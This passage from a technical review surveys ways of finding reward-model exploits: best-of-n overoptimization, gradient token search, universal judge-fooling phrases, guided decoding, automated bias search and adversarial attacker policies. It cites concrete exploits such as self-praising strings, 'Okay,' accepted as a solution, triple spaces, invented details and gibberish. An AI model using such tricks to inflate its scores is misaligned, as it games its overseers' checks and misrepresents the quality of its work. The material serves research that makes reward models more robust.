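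Whether Q starts to fall as n grows depends on the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues model the score as true quality plus an independent error, where quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, a larger n always helps. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often, quality levels off. If extreme errors are more common still, a very high score indicates almost nothing about quality, and the selected response ends up no better than a random one. Selection can do worse than random if the errors are largest on bad responses, even when they are normally distributed. In one simulation of this kind, quality declined even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

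Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar result for tasks with checkable answers. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls, and the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at around

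$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

The value of n is very sensitive to the spread. With a gap of 2 between the means and $\sigma_c = 1$, n is about 3,000 if $\sigma_w$ is 1.5 but only about 7 if $\sigma_w$ is 2.

Some reward models only pass or fail a response. If a share p of responses is correct, and the reward model passes a share f of the wrong ones and fails a share m of the correct ones, the accuracy among passing responses is

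$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

No value of n can raise accuracy above this ceiling. With p and f both at 1% and no missed correct answers, half of the passing responses are wrong. If f is zero, missed correct answers only increase the number of samples the search needs. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) emphasizes this asymmetry between false passes and missed answers. The ceiling is lowest on the hardest prompts, where p is small. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts checked responses that had passed a verifier, and the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. A tester looking for exploits should therefore start with the prompts the model nearly always fails.

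### How often it happens

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 responses per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, selected among them with the public OASST reward model, and measured large losses in accuracy. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. In one example, the question states how much laundry Sarah does and that Raymond does half as much. The response ranked first out of 1,000 gave numbered steps and a confident explanation, but halved David's laundry instead of Sarah's.

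Gui and colleagues found fewer failures when they tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using public pools of 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of responses by score was worse than average. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. For three others, any selection was worse than taking a random response. InternLM2-7B lost 17.1 points by n = 32, and Nemotron-340B, a far larger model, lost 7.6.

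These results are compatible, because 32 samples mostly test the top 3% of responses and can't reveal a rarer flaw. Yano and colleagues drew 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, and scored them with six top-ranked reward models from RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark that reWordBench is based on. Correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers often varied more, which is the condition for an eventual decline. A large n doesn't always cause a decline, though. Gui and colleagues also drew 256 responses per problem on MATH-500 and GSM8K, and found no clear decline for any of four reward models that were given both question and answer.

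Noisy training labels make quality start to fall at a smaller n. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), earlier work by Dubois and colleagues found that quality fell beyond n = 16 when 25% of the preference labels were noisy, which is about the rate at which human raters disagree.

### Remedies at selection time

The simplest remedy is to limit n. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled data to choose a limit for each combination of task and reward model, and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points over always using n = 32. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, also needs some gold verdicts to find the best n. Yano and colleagues avoid labels by fitting two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treating the higher-scoring group as correct. They stop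 sampling once the formula for $n^\star$ predicts a decline. This improved accuracy on problems where selection had been harmful, but it relies on correct answers scoring higher on average. If the higher-scoring group consists of exploits, the method treats them as correct.

Selection can also follow the scores less strictly. Soft best-of-n picks response i with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the response's score, so a small λ gives nearly random choices and a large one gives ordinary best-of-n. In Gui and colleagues' six bad combinations, a version based on ranks gained about as much as limiting n did.

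Yu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and use its prediction error as the penalty. Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. The incorrect laundry answer dropped from first place to 996th, though Yu and colleagues think this was probably because the answer didn't follow the required format, not because the network detected the mistake. On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting by the penalty alone reached 22.1%, compared with 11.0% when the penalty was combined with the reward model's scores, so those scores made selection worse there.

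Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. The less often the starting model writes good responses, the larger the unavoidable loss can be. They measure a reward model by its average squared error on the starting model's responses, which can be small even when the score for a rare response is far off. In the invented example, the score is off by 12 points once in 10,000 responses, which gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.12. Their own method, which uses rejection sampling to stay closer to the starting model, provably doesn't get worse as n grows, although Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative in practice.

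None of these methods changes the reward model, so a policy trained on its scores could still learn an exploit that they keep out of the selected responses.

### What the search offers and what it misses

Best-of-n needs only samples and scores, so a tester can run it without access to the reward model's weights or gradients. The starting model wrote every response that the search returns, so a developer doesn't have to wonder whether a language model could produce it, as they might with a string of look-alike characters in a fixed suite. If a deployed system also picks the highest-scoring of several responses, the test applies the same selection pressure as the system.

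Best-of-n selection is unlikely to find exploits that the starting model almost never writes. In the invented example, reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.2) raised the exploit to 96% of responses. Best-of-n would need more than 30,000 samples per prompt to match that, and more than 3 million for an exploit a hundred times rarer. Longer exploits are even harder to find. If the starting model chooses each token of a ten-token phrase with probability 1 in 10, it writes the whole phrase about once in 10 billion attempts. A policy in training can learn such a phrase piece by piece if each piece raises the score a little, but best-of-n can't build on partial phrases because it draws every sample from the original model.

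## Gradient attacks, guided decoding and search over described features

Some searches, like best-of-n, don't require training a policy, but they can also improve a response that is nearly an exploit, which best-of-n can't do. They keep the most promising candidates found so far, change them and check whether the results are better. Their output can be apparent gibberish, a whole response or a one-line description of a habit, such as putting triple spaces between words.

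### Gradient search over tokens

The gradient of a reward model's score shows how the score would change if each number in the input changed slightly. That is enough to guide an attack on an image model, because any pixel can become slightly brighter. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another token. The reward model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its score varies smoothly with those numbers. But a tester who follows the gradient will soon reach an embedding that doesn't belong to any token.

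One way around this is to let each position in the text hold a blend of tokens. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), every token in the vocabulary has a probability at every position, and the model receives the probabilities in place of actual tokens. Probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the gradient. To keep each blend close to a single token, the method draws it from a distribution called the Gumbel-softmax, in which token $j$ has the weight

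$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\theta_k + g_k)/T\big)}$$

The search adjusts the numbers $\theta_j$, while $g_j$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature. When $T$ is close to zero, almost all the weight falls on one token. At the end, the tester samples real tokens from the final probabilities. The sampled text may score poorly, because a blend can score highly even if no real text near it does. Still, *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a study of reward models that grade reasoning step by step, used a relaxation of this general kind to raise one model's score from 0.24 to 0.95.

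The other approach uses only real tokens and treats the gradient as a source of suggestions. Its best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), began as a way to find text that makes chatbots comply with harmful requests. Let $e_v$ be the embedding of token $v$. The gradient gives an estimate of how much the score would change if $v$ replaced the token now at position $i$:

$$\Delta_{i,v} \approx (e_v - e_{y_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{y_i}} r(x,y)$$

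With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about $10^{54}$ possible ten-token strings, but only 2.56 million ways to change one token of a given ten-token string. A single gradient calculation estimates how each of these changes would affect the score. The estimates are rough because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token isn't a small change. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) explains that GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then evaluates the true objective for those candidates and keeps the best. By repeating this many times, GCG can build a long phrase gradually, provided that some single replacement raises the score at each stage.

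### Universal phrases

Gradient-based search doesn't always work best. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for short phrases that would raise a language-model judge's score when added to the end of any text. A simpler greedy search did better than GCG, which uses gradients. The greedy search goes through a list of English words, adds the one that raises the average score most, and repeats.

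They ran the search on a 3-billion-parameter judge, using as few as 24 texts. Four words were enough to raise its average score for summaries from 3.7 to 4.7 out of 5, and for dialogue responses from 2.9 to 4.6. When the judge compared two texts instead of scoring one, the phrases raised the average win probability from 50% to at most 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase is harder to find for comparisons because it must work whatever the other text says. A reward model of the usual kind scores each response separately, which makes it more like the vulnerable judge. (The judges here were general language models following a prompt, though, and had no training on preference data for this purpose.)

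Some of the phrases also fooled larger judges that the search had never used, including GPT-3.5. They worked especially well when the judge rated how naturally a response continued a conversation, and less well when it rated overall quality.

A universal phrase is more worrying than a string that works for one prompt, because a policy that learned to add it would score higher on every prompt. But these phrases look odd, and a filter for unnatural text caught about 80% or more of the altered texts. Between a fifth and almost half of the texts it flagged were unaltered.

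### Scoring every one-word answer

If the response is only one token long, a tester can try every token in the vocabulary. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with ten public reward models, whose vocabularies range from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Their main prompt was a request for the greatest thing ever, in one word.

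The highest-scoring answers were mostly sensible. One reward model, built on Google's Gemma 2, gave its highest scores to words such as "LOVE" and "felicity". It also gave a very high score to "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another model from the same developer, built on Meta's Llama 3.2, scored "freedom" highest.

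More troublingly, the Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, between "jihadists" and a fragment of computer code. Christian and colleagues think this happens because words for minority groups appear so often in the rejected responses of safety training data. This is a serious error but not an exploit, because the score is too low rather than too high. A policy trained on such scores would tend to avoid mentioning these groups.

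Two other patterns could favor bad responses. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive the words were, eight of the ten models still gave higher scores to common words when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, but only two did when it asked for the best. Some answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both prompts, which suggests that a policy could score well by avoiding the question.

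As a human benchmark, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million comparisons from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The reward models' rankings correlated only moderately with the visitors' (0.22 to 0.39, depending on the model) and more strongly with one another's (0.55 on average). The visitors ranked "Universe" first, but the reward models ranked it 320th on average. However, the visitors saw pictures and weren't a representative sample.

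Christian and colleagues then used GCG to look for longer answers to the same kind of question in the Gemma-based model. The best single token had scored 4.6. A search over three tokens roughly doubled that score by adding formatting symbols. The word "LOVE" between the double asterisks that mark bold text scored 9.0, and a similar string containing "LIFE" scored 9.4.

For the prompt "What is the worst thing ever?", one search started from a row of x's and produced a string that begins "PHD HERE" and ends "This famous response WINS!" It scored 7.5, although it names nothing bad. The string contains a claim of expertise and self-praise, much like the "# good" comments that caused reward models to make errors in reWordBench. This similarity only suggests that the boasts raised the score, since any of the tokens or their combination could be responsible. A tester would have to add similar boasts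 to ordinary answers to find out.

### Keeping the search close to likely text

Most strings found by gradient search are also limited as evidence because a policy would almost never write them. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing among at each step. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports perplexities of $10^6$ to $10^8$ for strings from gradient-based attacks. At a perplexity of $10^6$, a model would write a given five-token string about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, compared with once in 100,000 at a perplexity of 10.

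Li and colleagues therefore search only among likely strings. They target judges that answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. The search starts from a question and a cue for the last step of a solution, and uses the judge itself as a text generator to list the 300 most likely first tokens. It extends these one token at a time and keeps fewer strings at each length, down to five strings of seven tokens. After the search, they check which strings turn a "No" into a "Yes". The resulting strings have perplexities between 1 and 100.

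Even with the search restricted in this way, when a string replaced the whole response, at least one string from the pool fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. One 30-billion-parameter judge accepted the single word "Okay," as a correct solution in 50% to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset. Strings found with a small judge also worked on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores responses from 1 to 5. It gave them 4 or more in 81% of cases, compared with 38% for the rejected responses they replaced.

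These are worst-case figures, since a policy usually writes more than one word. When Li and colleagues added the strings to the end of a wrong solution, the average success rate was 58% against the most vulnerable judge and 27.5% against the next. It was at most 23% against the other general-purpose judges and 0% against two specialized judges.

### Guided decoding

REFORM, a method from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), applies the same restriction to whole responses. It looks for clearly bad responses that the reward model scores too high and clearly good ones that it scores too low. It starts from a pair in the training data with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. A new bad response $y'_r$ is a failure if $r(x,y'_r) > r(x,y_c)$, and a new good response $y'_c$ is a failure if $r(x,y'_c) < r(x,y_r)$.

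To meet the first condition, Pathmanathan and Huang let a language model of known character write the text. For bad responses, they use a model $\pi^-$ aligned to preference data with the labels reversed. To meet the second, they let the reward model choose among that model's likeliest next tokens:

$$y_i = \arg\max_{t \,\in\, \text{top } k}\Big[\, r\big(x, [y_{<i}, t]\big) + \alpha \log \pi^-(t \mid x, y_{<i}) \Big]$$

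Here $y_{<i}$ is the response so far and $k$ is 5. The first term favors tokens that raise the score, and the second favors tokens the model is likely to write. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and brings the score to 1, while another has a probability of 0.1 and brings it to 3. With $\alpha = 1$ the totals are 0.3 and 0.7, so the less likely token ranks higher. With $\alpha = 2$ they are −0.4 and −1.6, so the likelier token ranks higher.

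To find good responses that score too low, a normally aligned model $\pi^+$ proposes tokens and the rule picks the one that minimizes $r - \alpha \log \pi^+$. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favor unlikely tokens and is presumably a misprint.) Both rules score unfinished responses with a reward model trained on finished ones. Earlier work found that this works tolerably well in practice, although it has little basis in theory.

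Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random perturbation and with attribute prompting, in which a large language model rewrites responses along attributes listed in advance. Neither alternative uses the reward model's scores, so this is close to a direct comparison of a search with a fixed suite. They trained reward models on two sets of safety-related preferences and used 512 test examples from each. REFORM found both bad responses that scored too high and good responses that scored too low, while the alternatives found the first kind but mostly missed the second.

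However, an exploit is a bad response with a high score, and REFORM had no clear advantage in finding these. Its coverage of them was weaker than its coverage of good responses. Choosing from the ten most likely tokens instead of five improved this coverage but made the text less readable. The comparison also allowed only one attempt per test example because of the cost, and search and rewriting methods might improve at different rates with more attempts.

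The published examples show that the first condition is hard to verify. One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The chosen response suggests glitter and scores 3.2, and the rejected one includes crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. REFORM's "good" response is a rambling refusal full of misspellings and scores −3.6. Pathmanathan and Huang used two large language models to check whether each response kept its class, but the check measured harmfulness, so a garbled refusal passes even though many people would prefer the glitter suggestion.

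Other examples are more convincing. To a question about stealing personal data, REFORM produced a badly misspelled answer that recommends malware and mistakes a cryptocurrency exchange for security software. It scored 6.0, compared with 3.4 for the dataset's chosen response. The chosen response also explains how to commit the crime, so the dataset had only bad options for this question.

REFORM then adds the failures it finds to the training data with the correct labels. Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier work had found such pairs especially influential. They trained a new reward model on the enlarged dataset and tested it with four hand-designed changes: wordiness, capitalized harmful words, repeated harmful words, and misspellings. They report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, though robustness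 to capitalization declined slightly. Accuracy on unchanged responses fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other. Training on examples found by search therefore improved the reward model's average robustness on a small fixed suite that was not used in the search.

### Searching for habits instead of texts

REFORM doesn't show why a response fooled the reward model, so a developer would have to compare many examples and guess. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) search directly for a description of the cause, which they call an attribute. An attribute can be anything a language model can add to a response without changing much else, such as a closing "Hope this helps!"

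They measure two bias strengths for each attribute $A$. Both use pairs of responses that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they have the attribute:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A}) - r(x, y_{\text{not }A})\big], \qquad J(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[j(x, y_{A}, y_{\text{not }A})\big]$$

$R(A)$ is the average number of points that the attribute adds to the reward model's score. $J(A)$ is the attribute's win rate with a gold judge, here the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, where $j$ is 1 if the judge picks the response with the attribute, 0 if it picks the other, and 0.5 for a tie. An attribute is a bias if it raises the score on average ($R(A) > 0$) but wins less than half the time with the judge ($J(A) < 0.5$). This is a weaker condition than being an exploit, because a response can be slightly worse than its twin and still be good.

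The search works on one topic at a time, such as requests for help with Python. Six language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes attributes that might explain the differences in score. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores before showing them to this model, so that it looks for faults in the answers the reward model scored highest.

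The 64 initial attributes then go through several rounds of testing. In each round, a language model rewrites responses to add each attribute, and the search measures both bias strengths. The search keeps up to 16 attributes with the best combinations of high $R(A)$ and low $J(A)$, and a language model proposes four variations of each. Wang and colleagues test the final candidates on new prompts, using models from three companies to rewrite the responses, and keep only those that people would consider undesirable.

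The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The most surprising result took four steps to find and came from questions about political events and figures.

| Step | Attribute | Effect on score, R(A) | Judge's win rate, J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
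| 2 | Wider gaps than usual (extra spacing) | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces in place of single ones | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The idea began with a typo in one of the sampled responses. The reward model correctly gave lower scores to text with typos, and even lower scores to text with doubled words. Doubled words probably survived the first selection because the judge never chose them, and no attribute can have a win rate below zero. The next variation was extra spacing, which raises the score. A search that kept only attributes with a positive effect would have dropped this line of variations at the start. Triple spaces raise the score less than the vaguer "extra spacing", but the judge almost never chooses them. The steps used different samples of prompts, so small differences between rows may be noise.

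The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, all from seven of the topics. Ten held up on a final test set, with significant results for both the reward model and the judge. The candidates include claims to have carried out a search, claims to learn continuously from conversations, and long paragraphs where short lines would suit the task better. Some are much less harmful, such as a suggestion that a person distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional.

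Another candidate, which the search found on questions about plausible events that never happened, was a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was a special case of something broader, so they wrote a more general attribute themselves: specific, false details about the event that aren't obviously wrong. These details raised the score by an average of 2.5 points, but the judge chose the responses containing them only 16% of the time.

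These two biases would probably affect training very differently. If the average effects applied to every response, the exact solution given earlier implies that at $\beta = 0.5$ a 2.5-point gain would make an answer with invented details about 150 times more likely relative to the same answer without them. A gain of 0.41 would make triple spaces only 2.3 times more likely, and none of the sampled responses contained triple spaces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of these biases because the text is so unlike what it normally writes. They still consider the biases worth finding because nobody can reliably predict what will emerge during optimization.

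To see what the first step might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases by adding a bonus or penalty to the scores of responses with certain attributes. They used three attributes that a program can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. The language model often proposed the right attribute even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the planted effect. It did much worse when nearly all or nearly none of the responses had the attribute. The exact rates are uncertain because each setting had only ten trials. The test suggests that the method rarely misses a common bias, but it provides little evidence about rare ones, which the method can find only through a lucky series of variations like the one that led to triple spaces.

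Such chains should make several rounds of variation more productive than proposing everything at once. Wang and colleagues compared testing 320 attributes in five rounds, in three rounds and in a single large batch. Five rounds did best and the single batch did worst, but they ran each version only once because of the cost.

The choice of topic also matters. On a broad mixture of prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that raised this reward model's scores. On requests for how-to guides, lists also raised them. A fixed suite that averages over all kinds of prompts could miss a bias that appears only on some topics.

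### Rubrics and explanations

Two other methods also produce descriptions, but these are meant to explain the reward model's choices in general, including the correct ones. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. A rubric earns a high reward if a judge that follows it agrees with the reward model about which responses are better.

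For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary chat users, one of the best rubrics ranked concrete results, such as code or lists, above accuracy. According to the rubric, the reward model also seemed to favor a confident tone and answers that accept the user's assumptions. These preferences could plausibly be exploited. But the rubrics for this reward model agreed with it on only about 76% of new comparisons, which leaves many of its choices unexplained. An exploit that almost never appears in ordinary comparisons would also barely affect the agreement score, so the rubric writer has little reason to include it.

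*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response higher than another. It checks each explanation by adding the named feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. The trained explainers' explanations passed 38% to 48% of the time, so most still failed after training.

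### From a finding to a test

The searches require different kinds of access and depend on different judges.

| Search | What it returns | What it needs from the reward model | How testers know the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-ranked token swaps | A string, often ungrammatical | Weights and gradients | Someone reads it |
| Beam search over likely tokens (Li and colleagues) | A short, natural string | Verdicts and token probabilities | The string doesn't solve the problem |
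| Guided decoding (Pathmanathan and Huang) | A whole response | Scores, including for unfinished responses | A badly behaved model wrote it, and judge models check it |
| Evolving descriptions (Wang and colleagues) | A described habit | Scores | A judge model compares rewritten pairs, and people review the list |

A string proves that the reward model is wrong about at least one text, but it is hard to generalize from. A developer who trains the reward model to reject "This famous response WINS!" may fix only that phrase. A REFORM response is easier to use because the developer can add it directly to the training data as half of a new pair.

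A described habit can become a new item in a fixed suite. The tester takes pairs in which one response is known to be better, adds the habit only to the worse one, and counts how often the worse one then scores higher. The search measures which habits a reward model overrates, which someone writing such items by hand would have to guess. It is unclear how well such an item would work on other reward models, because Wang and colleagues tested only one family, and Christian and colleagues found large differences even between models from the same developer.

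He and colleagues used descriptions as training data. From 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six habits that seemed to raise scores without improving the answer, including padding, needlessly formal language and repeating the user's details back to them. They added these habits to rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep ranking those responses lower. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward-hacking examples rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the descriptions account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained.

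## Training a policy to find exploits

The searches described so far do not change the model that writes the responses. A tester can also train that model, so that each successful response makes similar ones more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works this way too, but it is an inefficient way to look for exploits because good answers also score well. In the invented example, an excellent answer scores 10 and the empty claim of expert approval scores 12. A policy that already writes excellent answers gains only two points by switching. A tester can widen the gap by training an attacking policy on a reward that falls as true quality rises:

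$$r_{\text{attack}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, g(x,y)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attacker avoids good answers. With $\lambda = 1$, the excellent answer earns 10 − 10 = 0 and the exploit earns 12 − 0 = 12, so the exploit's advantage grows from 2 points to 12.

Training the attacker requires a value of $g$ for every response it writes, and in mathematics a program can supply it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains an attacker to rewrite one correct step of a solution so that it becomes wrong. A program checks whether the rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution. The attacker's reward is +1 if the step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The attacker and the reward model are trained in alternation,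 with the reward model trained on an even mixture of correct steps and the attacker's wrong ones. Language models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average when guided by the resulting reward model than when guided by the best competing one.

Most prompts have no reference solution, so Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model in place of $g$. In two methods from 2026, TOMPA and Adversarial Reward Auditing, the attacker's reward has no term for being wrong, and the methods obtain bad responses in other ways.

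### Two reward models that disagree

The attacker's reward combines the score $R_1$ from the target reward model with the score $R_2$ from the second one:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both reward models' scores are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$ and set the penalty $C$ to 25. The paper prints −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus and is presumably a mistake. The table shows the attacker's reward for four invented responses, with $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0.

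| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| Bad answer that only the target overrates | 1 | −3 | 31 |
| Bad answer that both overrate | 3 | 2 | −17 |
| Bad answer that both score low | −2 | −3 | −27 |

Without the threshold, the last response would earn 28, almost as much as a real exploit, and the attacker could succeed by writing text that both models score low. When Bukharin and colleagues removed the threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to zero.

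The large $\lambda$ matters because, with $\lambda = 1$, a good answer that scores 4 and 1 would earn more than a bad one that scores 1 and −1.5. The two models' scores differ by 3 on the good answer and by only 2.5 on the bad one. Giving the two models equal weight cut the success rate to 16%.

A filter then keeps a response only if the target scores it above the threshold and $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses. Without the filter, the success rate was 73%.

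### What the attacker found

Bukharin and colleagues first tested Adv-RM in a synthetic setting like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on its labels. They defined success in two ways. An attack meets the standard definition if the target scores it above another response to the same prompt and the gold judge scores it below that response. It meets the strict definition if the target scores it above the average for the starting model and the gold judge scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average.

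| Method | Training prompts, standard | Training prompts, strict | Test prompts, standard | Test prompts, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trained ordinary policy | 8% | 3% | 8% | 1% |
| Synonym swaps | 10% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Style rewrites | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Responses taken from other prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adv-RM | 99% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The synonym swaps and style rewrites resemble the edits in a fixed suite, except that the testers used scores to select them. For each response, they generated at least 50 variants and kept those whose scores rose most. These methods can reveal inconsistencies, but swapping a few synonyms into a decent answer leaves it decent, so they almost never produce a terrible response with a high score. The zeros in the strict columns therefore don't show that the reward model is robust to such edits.

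The first row is more surprising. Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, which should have encouraged over-optimization. The policy, which was rewarded only for its score, mostly wrote good responses with small quirks such as excessive formatting. It rarely produced serious exploits, whereas the attacker found them for nearly every prompt. A successful attack therefore does not necessarily show what ordinary training will exploit.

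They then attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four people judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced each response. Two language models judged a larger set.

| Target | Exploit found | Success according to people | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
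| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

According to the human judges, synonym swaps and over-trained policies succeeded only 13% to 24% of the time against these models.

The 24% from Llama 405B is far below the human figure for the same attack. Part of the gap may come from the counting rule. The language models saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times, so an undecided judge lowers the success rate. Bukharin and colleagues add that the exploits may also fool the judges. DeepSeek-R1 erred in the other direction, counting 56% of the synonym swaps against the Skywork model as successful, while people counted 20%. A tester who relies on one language model as a judge could therefore badly misjudge how vulnerable a reward model is.

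Each reward model had a different weakness, and exploits found on one mostly failed on the others. There was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model, but none between the two Nemotron models. Adding a "no punctuation" item to a fixed suite would give a developer a good test of the 340-billion-parameter model, but perhaps not of any other.

### Retraining on the finds

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each exploiting response with one of the starting model's better responses to the same prompt and labelled the exploiting response as rejected. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. This shows only that this kind of attacker, with this kind of second reward model, could no longer find exploits.

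The better evidence comes from training ordinary policies on the repaired reward models. According to outside judges, these policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional reward model. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later.

The reward model's overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, rising from 83.3% to 84.0%. It gained 2.9 points on Chat Hard and lost 1.1 on Chat. These scores would have given a developer little sign that one of the two reward models could guide training for much longer than the other.

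It is less clear that the particular exploits were responsible. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with RRM, a method that trains a reward model to reject responses taken from other prompts. Such responses never succeeded as attacks, but training on them was still one of the strongest alternatives to Adv-RM. Some of the benefit may come just from showing a reward model more kinds of bad text. Adv-RM made training more stable than RRM, which suggests that the exploits it finds add something. Adding many more than 1,000 of them made the resulting policies worse, probably because the exploits resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

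### Searching outside natural language

An attacker that starts as a chatbot writes fluent text at first, which limits the exploits it tries early on. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that removes this limit, the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA).

A language model outputs numbers, and a table called a tokenizer translates each number into a piece of text. TOMPA translates the attacker's numbers with either a different language model's table or a fixed random shuffle of the attacker's own vocabulary, so a fluent sentence turns into nonsense before the reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to output the numbers whose translations scored well. The method needs only the target's scores, not a second reward model or a gold judge. The examples Zhang and colleagues published are plainly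 gibberish, though in principle the attacker could learn to write sequences that decode into a real answer.

They mainly attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the RewardBench 2 leader that Wang and colleagues had found to reward triple spaces. They also attacked a related model built on Qwen3-8B. The table shows average scores over 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt for each attack.

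| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.5 | +8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Attack through another model's table | +33.6 | +16.9 |
| Attack through a shuffled vocabulary | +43.8 | +14.8 |

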